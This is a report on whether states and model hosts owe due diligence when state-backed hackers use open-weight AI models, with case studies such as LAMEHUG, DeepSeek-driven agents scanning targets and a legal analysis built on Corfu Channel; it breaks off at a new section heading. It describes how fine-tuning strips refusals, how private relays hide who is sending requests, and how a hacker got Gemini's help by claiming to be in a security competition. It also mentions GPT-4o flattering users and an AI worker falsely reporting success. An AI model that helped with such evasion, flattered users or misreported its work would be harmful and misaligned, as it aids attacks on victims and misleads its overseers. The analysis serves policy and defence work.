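# Due diligence duties of states and hosts when open-weight AI models are used in state-sponsored hacking

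## What are open-weight models, and who hosts them?

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose developer has published its trained parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run and alter it. Hackers who work for governments now use such models, sometimes on their own machines and sometimes through a company in a third country. Under international law, due diligence is the reasonable effort a state must make to stop people from using its territory to harm the rights of other states. Governments disagree about whether this standard binds them in cyberspace, and nobody has settled what it would mean for a state where a company publishes or runs an AI model. The companies answer to domestic law, which differs from country to country. The duties that international or domestic law can sensibly impose depend on what these companies hold, see and control.

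### What a developer publishes

A model's weights are numbers, and a large model has billions of them. Training sets their values, which determine how the model responds to an input. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment with contributions from more than 100 experts, puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Copying the finished weights costs almost nothing, and anyone with a copy has most of what the developer paid for.

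Many people use AI through a developer's own app or application programming interface (API), a channel through which other software sends requests to the model. The developer keeps control of the weights. The user sends text and gets text back, and the developer can log the exchange, refuse it or close the account. An open-weight release takes the developer out of the exchange. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), a study of China's open-weight developers, describes how anyone can then run the model outside the developer's app or API and adapt it to new purposes.

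Journalists and companies often call these models "open source", which is mostly wrong. A fully open-source release also includes the training code and data, which few developers publish. The *International AI Safety Report* ranks models by how open they are. Users could access Anthropic's Claude 4 only through a service, but they can download the weights of DeepSeek R1 and Meta's Llama 4. BLOOM, from the research project BigScience, also comes with its data and code, under a licence that restricts some uses. The lack of training data matters a good deal to scientists but hardly at all to hackers, because the weights alone are enough to run a model and train it further.

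Developers train models to refuse harmful requests and often add filters that screen inputs and outputs. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, point out that anyone with the weights can trivially disable the filters. Removing the trained refusals takes a little more work and requires a short round of extra training, called fine-tuning. Some developers have tried to make models resist such fine-tuning. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, a few dozen training examples and some minutes were enough to undo the methods available in 2025. A hacker may not even need to fine-tune a model, since public sites already host thousands of text models with their safeguards removed.

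Keeping dangerous material out of the training data is harder to undo, because a user cannot simply reactivate what the model never learned. It is doubtful that this can work for hacking. Casper and colleagues list it as an open problem because the skills of attack and defence overlap so much.

Hackers who choose an open model also give up less capability than they used to. The UK AI Security Institute found that open models trail closed ones in cyber capability by four to seven months, down from six to ten, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

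### Why nobody can recall a release

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI was able to go back to an earlier version because it controlled access to the model. Casper and colleagues compare this case with gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released with open weights later that year and which users were downloading more than three million times a month. If that model had shown the same fault, OpenAI could have published a better one but could not have made anyone switch to it.

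A site that stores the file can still delete it. The *International AI Safety Report* treats removal as a significant barrier to casual malicious users, and the UK AI Security Institute expects a halt to downloads to slow a model's spread. But these measures do little against a government's hackers, who can keep their own copy or find one that somebody has posted elsewhere. The licence often permits such reposting. Alibaba's Qwen3 and DeepSeek R1 were released under the Apache 2.0 and MIT licences, which, as Meinhardt and colleagues note, allow broad use, modification and redistribution. A person who republishes a deleted copy may therefore not be breaching the licence.

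The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* describes open-weight models as coming with "no undo button". *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) likewise calls release "one-directional", because a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. The framework's recommendations have no legal force, but they carry some weight because one of the two organisations behind them, Z.AI, is a Chinese developer of open-weight models. The other, Concordia AI, is a social enterprise that works on AI safety. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that states share an interest in managing the misuse of open-weight models because the risks cross borders and nobody can reverse them, but this shared interest is not yet an obligation.

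### Four routes to a model, and what each company sees

A hacker can download an open-weight model from a repository, a site that stores model files, and run it on their own hardware or on machines rented from a compute provider. They can also send requests to an inference host, a company that runs the model on its own machines and returns answers over the internet. The word "host" covers repositories, compute providers and inference hosts. One firm can have more than one of these roles, and what it can see depends on the role.

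The American company Hugging Face runs the best-known repository of AI models, with more than two million. Visitors can download openly published files without an account. As of September 2025, Hugging Face's *Hub Rate limits* page listed a limit of 3,000 file requests every five minutes for anonymous visitors, counted by network (IP) address. A free account raised the limit only to 5,000. GitHub, a software-sharing site that also hosts models, logs the IP address, device, session details and time of each request. A repository therefore has a record that a machine downloaded a file, but a hacker can disguise that machine.

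Developers can set stricter conditions for access. To get Meta's Llama models, users must sign in, give personal information, accept a licence and wait up to a few days for a review, according to Meta's *Hugging Face* instructions. These checks apply only to downloads from that page, though. An approved user can pass the file to others, and Tse and colleagues note that use restrictions do not reliably carry over when people upload altered versions.

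**Inference hosts.** The hacker's instructions pass through the host's machines, so this is the only route on which a company could read them. The host chooses whether to keep them. Hugging Face also forwards requests to outside inference hosts. Under its *Security & Compliance* terms for that service, it stores neither the request nor the reply, but it keeps debugging logs for up to 30 days. Each outside host applies its own policy, so a prompt may pass through two companies without either retaining it.

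The cloud company DigitalOcean offers a batch-processing service that does not store prompts after a job ends, but keeps content that violates its policies for up to a year for law enforcement. The service sends these jobs to closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic, but there is no obvious technical reason why a host of open-weight models could not keep the same kind of evidence.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), which drew on interviews with commercial providers, gives the fullest account of hosting through compute providers. A provider collects the customer's name, billing address, card details, IP address and device identifiers, many of which the customer can fake. It also records which hardware the customer rented and for how long, which is very hard to falsify because the bill depends on it. By design, the provider normally cannot inspect the customer's code or data. It can easily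 cut off an account, but in 2024 it could not block a particular model without inspecting the customer's work.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also discusses how a provider might recognise AI work from outward signs such as power consumption and network traffic. These methods are designed to detect companies that train leading models on tens of thousands of chips, and they deliberately exclude the great majority of smaller jobs. A hacking group that runs a finished model needs far less hardware, so its work would probably be among the jobs excluded. The paper adds that nobody has systematically tested such methods against customers who disguise their work, and that a customer refused by one provider can spread the job over several others, or over several countries.

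When hackers run an open-weight model on their own hardware, no company is involved once they have the file. Tse and colleagues observe that the largest of these models take substantial computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune, which concentrates the risk among well-resourced actors. State-backed hackers are the most likely to have those resources.

| Route | Account and payment | Network address | Prompts and outputs | What the company can stop |
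|---|---|---|---|---|
| Download from a repository | Neither for an open download; personal details if the developer gates the model | Yes, with the time of the request | No | Further downloads from its own site, but not the use of existing copies |
| Requests to an inference host | Usually both | Yes | Both pass through its machines; retention depends on its policy | A single request, an account, or all use of the model on its service |
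| Machines rented from a compute provider | Both, though the customer can fake much of the information | Yes | Not normally | The account, but not one particular model |
| The attacker's own hardware | No company has any | No company has it | No company has them | Nothing |

These technical possibilities and company practices do not establish that the law requires a host to look for misuse, keep records or act. They do limit how effective any such requirement could be, because a hacker who loses an account with an inference host can switch to a route on which companies see less. Strict rules for inference hosts alone would catch careless and poorly funded hackers first.

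### Attribution and due diligence

A state-sponsored intrusion is unauthorised entry into computer systems by a state's own organs, such as an intelligence service, or by a group the state directs, controls or supports. Officials and researchers talk about "attributing" such an intrusion in two senses that are easy to confuse.

In technical work, attribution means identifying who carried out an operation from traces such as network addresses, malicious code and the attackers' habits. In law, it means treating conduct as the act of a state. Investigators may be quite sure which group broke into a network but lack proof that it is tied to a government. Even with that proof, the law generally treats the group's acts as the state's own if the group acts on the state's instructions or under its control, but usually not if the state only provides money or shelter.

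Open weights make attacks harder to trace. De Gregorio (2025), in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs*, explains that an attacker can disable watermarks (hidden marks that identify a model's output) and run the model where no outsider keeps a record. A host's logs can supply some of the missing evidence. *Governing Through the Cloud* recommends that compute providers keep records partly for this purpose, much as banks and telephone companies do for the police. But the address in a log identifies a connection at best. A lawyer still has to link that connection to a person, and the person to a government.

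The central legal distinction is between attribution, which makes a state responsible for its own operations, and due diligence, which makes it responsible for failing to stop the operations of others. Under due diligence, the wrong is the state's own inaction, so the victim does not have to prove that the state was behind the hackers. The duty is one of conduct, not of result, so a state that makes a reasonable effort has not breached it even if the attack succeeds.

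Suppose the intelligence service of state A takes a model trained by a company in state B, runs it through an inference host in state C, and breaks into a hospital in state D. If the evidence is good enough, D can attribute the intrusion to A and hold it responsible. B is the developer state, where the company that trained and published the model has its seat. C is the host state, in whose territory or under whose jurisdiction the host operates. Because neither B nor C carried out the intrusion, a complaint by D against either would have to rest on due diligence. C can still order the host to close an account, but the company in B gave up that kind of control when it published the weights.

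The developer state and the host state are often different countries. Meinhardt and colleagues report that between August 2024 and August 2025, models from Chinese developers accounted for 17.1 per cent of all downloads from Hugging Face, and models from American developers for 15.8 per cent. They add that no central source has complete information on where open models end up, so B has little idea who is running its companies' models, or where.

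A case like this raises three questions. The first is what states owe each other. The answer lies partly in binding rules, which come from treaties or custom (general practice that states accept as law), and partly in voluntary norms, which states have agreed at the United Nations and which create no legal obligation by themselves. The second is what the host owes under domestic law. International due diligence does not bind companies directly, so the host's duties come from the statutes and courts of the countries where it does business. The third is what such a case should mean for the release of open weights, and many of the answers to that are proposals, not law. A state that ignored a known intrusion through an inference host might well have failed in its duty, but it could still have no obligation to restrict what its developers publish.

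## How have state-backed hackers used open-weight models?

LAMEHUG, malware that Ukraine reported in July 2025, is the clearest public case of a state-sponsored intrusion that relied on an open-weight model. Investigators linked it to a Russian group and identified both the model and the company whose service the hackers used to access it. Reports from 2026 describe heavier use of open-weight models by Chinese hackers, but none of them establishes all three points.

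### LAMEHUG

On 10 July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, learned that executive authorities were receiving emails in the name of a ministry representative, with the LAMEHUG malware in an attached archive. According to CERT-UA's *UAC-0001 cyberattacks on the security and defense sector* (2025), the attackers sent the emails from an account they had broken into and ran the operation from other people's compromised systems. *Analyzing LAMEHUG* (Simonovich, 2025) dates the public notice to 17 July and treats LAMEHUG as the first known malware to use a large language model in the attack itself.

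The LAMEHUG malware contained short written descriptions of tasks instead of the commands that malware usually carries in its code. It sent these descriptions through Hugging Face's API to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an Alibaba model for programming, and ran whatever commands the model returned. The commands collected basic information about the computer and copied office documents, PDFs and text files, which the malware then sent to the attackers. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes a version disguised as an image generator, which queried the model in the background while the user generated images.

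The model's contribution was modest, because the operators had fixed the task descriptions in advance and a competent programmer could have written the resulting commands by hand. Infosecurity Magazine's *MITRE*, an interview with researchers at the American non-profit of that name, presents LAMEHUG as a "primitive" testbed for later attacks. The design still has some use to attackers, because security teams have trouble detecting malicious code that a program generates only when it runs, as SentinelOne's *LLM-Enabled Malware In the Wild* notes. But it also makes the malware dependent on an outside company, and the malware stops receiving commands if that host stops responding.

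CERT-UA linked the activity with moderate confidence to UAC-0001, a group also known as APT28. SSSCIP's *APT28 Targets Security and Defence Sector with AI-Powered Software* (2025), a statement from the Ukrainian agency that CERT-UA belongs to, adds that Russian special services control the group. Google named APT28 as the user without qualification, called the group Russian government-backed, and said it had seen the malware in June, before the Ukrainian notice. Google calls the malware PROMPTSTEAL, but MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hacking groups and their tools, treats it as the same program CERT-UA reported and also lists APT28 as its user. The catalogue draws on published reports, so its listing adds little independent support.

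Google's earlier sighting of the malware suggests that two organisations separately linked it to APT28. But Google does not explain in its report how it made that link, and a technical match alone would not make Russia legally responsible.

**What Hugging Face could have known.** A program that calls Hugging Face's API normally identifies itself with a token, a string of characters tied to an account. The Hacker News (2025), citing the security company Cato Networks, reported that the LAMEHUG malware used about 270 tokens. Google thinks the hackers probably stole them. Intezer's *How attackers are gaining access to LLM inference* says it is unclear whether the malware carries a token or registers one when it runs, and notes that Hugging Face's free tier does not require a credit card. The researchers may have looked at different samples, since Google found that the hackers kept changing the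 program.

Either way, the account records would have done little to identify the hackers. Stolen tokens lead to the people they were stolen from, and a free account need not contain payment details. The malware made its requests from the infected computers, so the logged network addresses would point to offices in Ukraine. Those addresses would be of little use for finding the attackers, but they could be very useful for finding and warning the victims.

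The prompts were not obviously criminal, since a system administrator might also ask for commands that list a computer's hardware or copy a set of documents. The suspicious part was that the same wording arrived under many different tokens. To notice this, a host would have to retain prompts or at least compare them as they came in. Hugging Face does not store the prompts it forwards, and if its 30-day limit on debugging logs already applied in 2025, any logs from early June were gone by the time CERT-UA published its notice.

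From 17 July, anyone, including Hugging Face, could read which model and which service the malware used. It is unclear whether the company then revoked the tokens or searched for the prompts, and it does not appear to have made a public statement about the case. Google reported that it had disabled the assets behind PROMPTFLUX, another experimental program, which called Google's Gemini model, but it did not mention any such step by anyone in its account of PROMPTSTEAL.

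The facts come close to the four-state example in the previous section. The suspected attacker is Russia, the developer state is China, the victim is Ukraine, and the host state is the United States, unless Hugging Face passed the requests to an inference host in another country. Alibaba had no part in the exchange, so Hugging Face was the only known company that had a chance to interrupt it.

### TeamT5's findings on Chinese groups

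In August 2026 TeamT5, a Taiwanese research firm, reported that state-affiliated Chinese groups had more than doubled their number of attacks since they began to use AI, according to NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*. The groups used DeepSeek and other open models for mundane tasks, and also used AI to develop advanced malware. The hackers were experienced, and the models they used were far less capable than the best available.

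This is the strongest evidence that state-backed use of open-weight models goes beyond a single experiment, but it doesn't support very precise conclusions. TeamT5 could not always identify the model a group used, and OODA Loop's *China's Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* reports only that DeepSeek's models are popular with hackers in general. Without knowing the model, researchers can hardly tell whether it ran on the group's own machines or on a company's.

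The doubling is also hard to interpret. It is unclear which periods TeamT5 compared and what it counted as one attack. The groups may have hired more people or received new orders in the same months, or TeamT5 may have become better at spotting them. A comparison with similar groups that had not adopted AI would help show whether it caused the increase. AI plausibly helped, since a tool that takes over routine work leaves time for more targets, but the size of the effect is unknown.

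It is generally hard to identify which model hackers used. Investigators could identify the model behind LAMEHUG because the malware contacted a named service during the attack. Most reported uses of AI happen earlier, when hackers write or improve their tools, and the finished code may contain no trace of the model. Trend Micro's *2026 H1 APT Report* (2026) describes Earth Krahang, a China-aligned group that attacks governments and defence organisations. The group used generative AI to improve a publicly available exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw). It also installed Trae, a coding tool from the Chinese company ByteDance, on its server, but the tool's presence does not show which model answered its requests.

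The security company Bitdefender likewise reported in August 2026 that a Chinese espionage group was using AI to expand its malware. Uren (2026), in *China's AI-Enabled APT Operations Are Getting Interesting*, discusses the seven families of remote access tools in that report and expects attribution to get much harder if the practice spreads. Investigators often group attacks by the habits visible in the attackers' code, and a group that can easily produce new tools has fewer such habits. Neither case establishes that the hackers used an open-weight model, so both support TeamT5's account of growing AI use but not its point about DeepSeek.

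### What the hackers' own files reveal

Better evidence about which models hackers used and how they accessed them comes from servers they left open to the internet by mistake. Researchers could read the scripts, settings and session logs on those servers, but these cases have the weakest links to a state.

*Suspected Chinese Operators Use Claude Code and DeepSeek* (2026) describes an exposed directory of 2,431 files that the security company Hunt.io found on a server in Hong Kong in June 2026. The operators had broken into a Thai government administrative system, an Afghan government application and two Taiwanese companies. They had also scanned more than 5,890 government machines in ten countries and prepared fake web pages for two local government bodies in the United States. The Afghan application handled citizens' complaints, which could help an intelligence service spot early signs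 of unrest.

In the logs, DeepSeek-v4-pro did the reasoning and wrote scripts, while Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, executed commands and kept the sessions going. It is possible that no Claude model took part and that Anthropic received few or none of the prompts, because Claude Code runs on the user's machine and users can connect software of this kind to other developers' models. Hunt.io also calls DeepSeek the "underlying reasoning model". Hunt.io does not establish how the operators reached DeepSeek. They could have used the developer's API, another inference host or their own hardware.

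Accounts of who was responsible differ. Deepwatch, another security company, summarised the campaign as attributed "with high confidence" to suspected Chinese state-sponsored operators. The original research describes the language of the notes, the Hong Kong servers and the choice of targets only as consistent with China-based activity. It does not name a group or assert that a government was behind the campaign. The choice of targets makes state sponsorship plausible, but the operators also attacked payment and billing companies, which would fit ordinary crime at least as well.

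Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, recovered another operator's logs, including a detailed session from 7 May 2026. Unit 42 describes the operator, a Chinese speaker in Zhuhai, as opportunistic and reports no link to a state. The operator maintained a public tool for tracking new software flaws. They connected DeepSeek to Hermes Agent, an open-source framework that lets a model use a computer, and gave it instructions over Telegram.

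After the first instruction, the system worked with no further recorded input. It found 84 installations of one product, only one of them vulnerable, and failed to break in. It then compared ten families of products and chose another with 25,209 exposed installations in China. It sampled about 100 of these, probed roughly 40 and found three with the vulnerable version. It failed again because the forms it needed required a login.

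The operator did all of the confirmed damage manually, taking data from three organisations and running commands on 11 other systems. Unit 42 considers autonomous attacks of this kind viable and thinks these failed narrowly, since a target with weaker settings would have been vulnerable. The logs support the claim of viability for finding and ranking targets, which the system did in minutes and Unit 42 estimates would have taken hundreds of hours of human work. But they show no successful autonomous intrusion. The record is incomplete because the operator had deleted a list of further targets before the researchers arrived.

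The recovered settings show direct connections to DeepSeek's own API, although some summaries of the case describe the model as running locally. The public weights made no practical difference, because DeepSeek was the inference host for its own model. It could in principle have read the requests that guided the search for targets and closed the account. Unit 42 does not report that DeepSeek did either. In a case like this, China would be both the developer state and the host state.

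Operators can also make their requests to AI models harder to trace. *Chinese-Speaking Operator Uses AI Agents to Target Government and Education Systems* (2026), which Hunt.io published on 3 September, describes software that split an intrusion into tasks and gave them to Claude, Qwen or DeepSeek. Some requests went to the developers' official APIs, and others could go through private relays under the operator's domain. One address on that domain ran a gateway program that can pool several subscriptions behind a single connection. A company that receives requests through such a gateway sees the pooled accounts and may not be able to tell who is using them.

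Hunt.io does not call this operator state-backed either. The targets included Indonesia's foreign ministry and the archives of Taiwan's Kuomintang party, which would interest Chinese intelligence. But the deepest intrusion was into the systems of a district government in mainland China, where the operator took 822 staff account records and some health documents. It is hard to see why a Chinese state agency would need to do that. The AI also wasted much effort. One AI worker's unsupported claim of success passed into later tasks, and more than 27 follow-up tests failed before the researchers found the files.

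### How this differs from the misuse of closed models

State-backed hackers also use closed models, and the public knows much more about this because developers can see how their models are used. Google reported in November 2025 that groups from North Korea, Iran and China had misused Gemini at every stage of their operations. An Iranian group, TEMP.Zagros, asked Gemini for help with a script that contained the address of its control server and an encryption key. Google used this information to disrupt the wider campaign, disabled the hackers' accounts and other assets, and trained its filters and the model on what it had learned. The February update to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) found that attackers had increased their use of AI again in the last quarter of 2025.

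In its September threat report, Anthropic (2026) likewise included a state espionage operator among the cases it disrupted. The company also warned that investigators can no longer infer who is behind an operation from its sophistication. For example, the Zhuhai operator was one person who used a model and an agent framework to do the kind of target research that might once have suggested a team.

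Control over access did not prevent all of this misuse. After Gemini refused to help a China-linked hacker, the hacker got useful answers by claiming to be in a cybersecurity competition. Google acted only after the model had given some help, but its control over access let it investigate, cut the user off and make the trick harder to repeat. An inference host for an open-weight model could do much of the same if it kept and examined the prompts.

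Detection may also move hackers towards open-weight models. OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards had refused requests and that, before Unit 42 shared its findings, it had disabled an account it believed was linked to the Zhuhai operator. Unit 42 thinks controls like these probably led the operator to DeepSeek, which had fewer restrictions. Unit 42 is inferring this from one person's choices. The operator had used Claude Code only to test connections, and may have preferred DeepSeek because of its price or because it was familiar.

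### Which access routes the evidence documents

| Case | Link to a state | Model | Access route |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMEHUG, 2025 | Russia's APT28: moderate confidence from CERT-UA, unqualified from Google Threat Intelligence Group | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct | Hugging Face's API |
| TeamT5's findings, August 2026 | State-affiliated Chinese groups | Often unidentified; DeepSeek popular | Not established |
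| Exposed Hong Kong server, June 2026 | Suspected Chinese operators, no state sponsorship asserted | DeepSeek-v4-pro, with Claude Code | Not established for DeepSeek |
| Unit 42's logs, May 2026 | None reported | DeepSeek | DeepSeek's own API |
| Hunt.io's second case, September 2026 | None reported | Claude, Qwen and DeepSeek | Developers' APIs and private relays |

Only one of these cases documents how hackers with an attributed link to a state reached an open-weight model, and they did so through an online inference service. Two other cases confirm that intruders have used such models through the developers' own APIs, but neither operator has a known state sponsor. None of the cases shows a state-backed group downloading a model and running it on its own or rented machines. TeamT5's findings are compatible with a group doing this, and it would be a sensible choice for one that wanted to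 keep its targets secret.

The lack of documented cases is weak evidence of how common private use is, because such use leaves no record with any company. All three sets of recovered files came from operators who carelessly left them open, so a disciplined intelligence service is the least likely to appear in this kind of evidence.

However, not every serious group necessarily runs its models privately. The operators in the recovered files could have downloaded DeepSeek, but at least two of them sent requests to a company that could read them. Hosted models are convenient and save users the cost of hardware. APT28 evidently accepted the same exposure, at least for what may have been an experiment. A state with control over the host would have had evidence to act on in that case.

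## What does due diligence require of a state?

A state's duty of due diligence begins when it knows, or should know, that somebody is using its territory to violate the rights of another state. The rule comes mostly from cases about sea mines, genocide and pollution, and lawyers disagree about how much prevention it requires. There is also a dispute over whether it binds states in cyberspace.

### The Corfu Channel case

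On 22 October 1946 a squadron of British warships sailed north from Corfu through a strait along the Albanian coast. According to the International Court of Justice's *Corfu Channel case, Judgment of April 9th, 1949* (1949), the destroyer Saumarez struck a mine in Albanian waters, and the Volage struck another while towing the Saumarez. Britain put its losses at 44 dead and 42 injured. Three weeks later British minesweepers cut 22 moored mines in the channel. The navy had checked the channel in early 1945 and found it clear.

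Britain argued that two Yugoslav ships had laid the mines with Albania's connivance. Its main witness reported seeing crews load mines onto the ships, but the Court wanted stronger proof for so grave an accusation and concluded that the minelayers were unknown. It still held Albania responsible, by 11 votes to 5 according to the International Court of Justice's summary of the judgment, *Corfu Channel Case (Merits)* (1949). The Court reasoned that Albania must have known about the minefield and had warned nobody.

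The Court derived the duty to warn from considerations of humanity, the freedom of shipping, and a state's more general obligation not to "knowingly" let anyone use its territory to violate the rights of other states. A judgment binds only the parties, but courts and scholars have since treated this last obligation as customary law. *Cyber Due Diligence* (Coco and de Souza Dias, 2021) calls it the Corfu Channel principle.

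The Court expected Albanian officials only to announce the minefield to shipping and warn any ships that came near. If the minelayers had worked the night before the British ships arrived, there might have been no time for a general announcement. But a lookout post reported the ships at about one in the afternoon, and the coastal authorities could still have warned them. The Court did not need to decide whether Albania could have stopped the minelayers, so a state can breach the duty simply by failing to warn of a danger it knows about.

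Later cases and expert texts have made the rule more specific. Coco and de Souza Dias find five recurring elements in duties of this kind: a link between the state and the harm, a particular type of harm, a degree of seriousness, some knowledge, and the capacity to act.

### A link through territory or control

Albania's link to the mines was simple, because they lay in its own waters. A state whose territory somebody else uses, as Albania's was, is called the territorial state. For cyber operations, the best-known account of the link is in the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a non-binding work in which a group of legal experts set out how they think existing international law applies. Dias and Coco quote its Rule 6 in *Cyber due diligence in international law*. Under that rule, a state must exercise due diligence over its own territory and over any territory or cyber infrastructure that its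 government controls. That would include a government network on a military base abroad.

An attack can pass through several countries between the attacker and the victim. Coco and de Souza Dias think that a state the traffic only passes through also has a duty if it knows of the operation and can do something about it, though some other scholars disagree. In practice, these two conditions would excuse most transit states, since few could pick out one group's traffic in time.

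### An act contrary to another state's rights

The Corfu Channel duty covers acts "contrary to the rights of other States", wording that is awkward to apply to private hackers because most rules of international law bind states. A criminal gang that shuts down a foreign ministry's computers has not necessarily broken any of them. The Tallinn experts therefore asked whether the operation would have been unlawful if the territorial state had carried it out itself. If so, the state must not knowingly tolerate it from a gang.

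Coco and de Souza Dias accept that this test gives the right answer in most cases, but they think it does not quite match the Court's words. For example, a state may have a legal excuse for an act that is contrary to another state's rights, and may still owe compensation for the loss.

Due diligence is harder to apply to espionage. According to Coco and de Souza Dias, the Tallinn experts considered most cyber espionage lawful, although it may breach the victim's sovereignty if agents carry it out while physically in the victim's territory. Some lawyers also doubt that merely copying or corrupting data remotely infringes any right of the victim state. If they are correct, a territorial state could know about a spying operation and still have no duty under Corfu Channel to stop it. This matters because many state-sponsored intrusions, including LAMEHUG, have collected documents. A victim has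 a much stronger case if the hackers interfered with an election or disabled a bank's or hospital's systems.

**The no-harm duty.** International law also contains a "no-harm" duty, which applies even when no right has been violated. It goes back to the Trail Smelter arbitration, which the United States brought over fumes from a Canadian smelter. In 1941 the tribunal held that a state must protect other states against injurious acts by people within its jurisdiction. In 2001 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, wrote draft articles on preventing transboundary harm. Article 3 would oblige states to take all appropriate measures to prevent significant harm across borders, or at least to minimise the risk. The draft never became a treaty, but Coco and de Souza Dias consider Article 3 a statement of customary law.

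They also argue that the duty covers harm through computers, which would fill part of the gap that espionage leaves. The Trail Smelter tribunal relied on precedents about weapons and the treatment of foreigners as well as pollution, and the Commission's articles protect people and property as well as the environment. But the Commission confined its draft to physical harm to keep the subject manageable, not because it had decided that other harm was lawful. The articles therefore do not rule out a wider duty, but they provide little evidence of one. A claim about stolen data would be weaker under the no-harm duty than a claim about damaged machinery.

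### How serious must the harm be?

The Court's statement of the duty in Corfu Channel contains no threshold of harm. The Tallinn experts added one in Rule 6, which covers only operations with "serious adverse consequences" for the other state. Coco and de Souza Dias think the experts borrowed this threshold from the no-harm duty and so merged two separate rules.

If the experts did borrow the threshold of harm from the no-harm duty, they also raised it. The no-harm duty applies to "significant" harm, which the Commission explained as more than detectable but not necessarily serious or substantial. The Commission also combined the size of a possible harm with its likelihood, so a small chance of a disaster can be a significant risk, as can a high chance of more limited damage.

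The choice of threshold makes no difference in extreme cases. Nobody argues that a state must act because a gang defaced an unimportant government website, and an attack that cut off electricity to a city would meet any of these thresholds. The choice matters for cases in between, such as an intrusion that costs a few companies a lot of money without disrupting public services, which could well be significant but not serious.

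### What the state knew or should have known

A state has actual knowledge if, for example, its police have read a report that identifies the operation. It has constructive knowledge if it did not know but should have. In Corfu Channel, which concerned Albanian waters, the Court held that a state's control over its territory does not by itself prove either kind of knowledge or shift the burden of proof.

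The International Court of Justice balanced this with two rules that help the victim state. A state cannot answer a complaint just by claiming ignorance, and may have to explain, up to a point, how it used the means it had to investigate. The victim can also rely on indirect evidence, because it usually cannot investigate on another state's territory, but that evidence must leave no room for reasonable doubt.

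Britain had plenty of indirect evidence. Albania had been watching the strait closely and had fired towards British cruisers there in May 1946. Its lookouts had orders to report every movement. After the explosions, Albania protested about the British minesweepers but not about the minelaying, and it opened no inquiry. The nearest mine was 500 metres from the shore, and the Court's experts estimated that laying the mines had taken at least two hours. In a test on a moonless night in January 1949, the experts found that people at a coastal lookout post could see and hear a small ship without lights.

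The Court concluded from all this that the minelayers could not have laid the mines without Albania's knowledge. Coco and de Souza Dias cite the case to support the view that it is enough if a state "should have known", but the Court did not need that standard because it inferred that Albania did know.

**The Bosnian Genocide judgment.** The 2007 judgment in Bosnia's case against Serbia is better authority for constructive knowledge. Bosnian Serb forces killed thousands of Muslim men and boys after taking Srebrenica in July 1995. The International Court of Justice found that Serbia had failed in its duty to prevent the genocide, but not that it had committed the genocide or been complicit in it. The duty to prevent genocide began as soon as Serbia learned, or should normally have learned, of a serious risk, so Bosnia did not have to prove that leaders in Belgrade were certain a massacre would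 follow.

This standard is much easier to meet than the one for complicity, which required proof that Serbia knew the killers intended genocide. If the easier standard applied to hacking, a government could not protect itself by choosing not to read its own agencies' warnings.

Applying the case to hacking is risky for two reasons, though. First, the duty came from the Genocide Convention, and the Court warned that it was not setting a general rule for every duty of prevention. Second, Serbia had to act because of its influence over the forces in Bosnia, whereas under Corfu Channel a state answers for what happens in its own territory.

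Coco and de Souza Dias nevertheless draw on the judgment for cyber operations. They argue that a state must act once it knows, or should know, of a serious risk of an unlawful operation. They think the Corfu Channel duty requires a state to have the minimum institutions through which it could learn of such operations, but not to go looking for them. On this view, a detailed complaint with network addresses and times would normally make a state aware of the risk. A published threat report might show that the state should have known, depending on how specific the report was. The fact that an attack came through computers in the country would not be enough on its own.

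### Reasonable effort

Due diligence requires a state to use the means reasonably available to it, and what is reasonable depends on the circumstances. The rule that this is a duty "of conduct and not one of result" comes from the International Court of Justice's Bosnian Genocide judgment, and the court repeated it in its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change.

The Court's 2010 judgment in Pulp Mills helps show what "conduct" includes. Argentina had sued Uruguay over pulp mills on the river between them. The Court found that Uruguay had failed to notify and negotiate properly before it authorised the mills, but did not find that it had breached its duty to prevent pollution. A state can therefore breach its procedural duties even if nobody proves that its pollution controls were inadequate.

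The Court also held in Pulp Mills that due diligence requires a state to pass suitable laws, enforce them with some vigilance, and supervise both public and private operators. A country with a good computer crime law but no investigators would have trouble meeting this standard. For industrial projects that may cause significant harm across a border, the state must also assess the environmental impact beforehand.

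How much a state must do depends on its capacity. In its commentary on the 2001 articles, the International Law Commission expected more care from a state with a developed economy and highly evolved institutions. It also expected states to keep up with new technology. The Court took the same approach to capacity in the climate opinion but added that limited means cannot excuse undue delay or exempt a state altogether.

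Coco and de Souza Dias divide the effort into two obligations. A state must first set up a basic apparatus, such as a computer crime law and an authority that can receive and act on reports. They think this is probably an obligation of result, because otherwise a state that never built any institutions could always plead that it was unable to act. The state must then use the apparatus diligently. They add that reporting an incident and sharing information about it will be enough in many cases, which is close to what the Court expected of Albania.

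It is less clear when a state that has made too little effort is in breach. Coco and de Souza Dias think that a state breaches the Corfu Channel duty only when the harmful act occurs. Until then, other states can complain but have no breach to respond to. They argue that a state breaches the no-harm duty only if the harm occurs and the state also fails to compensate the victim.

This account of the no-harm duty is hard to reconcile with the climate opinion. The Court treated a state's failure to take the necessary regulatory measures as potentially wrongful in itself, and held that a victim must prove damage to obtain reparation but not to establish responsibility. Although the opinion concerned the climate, the Court based the point about damage on the general law of state responsibility.

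### Must a state prevent attacks before they begin?

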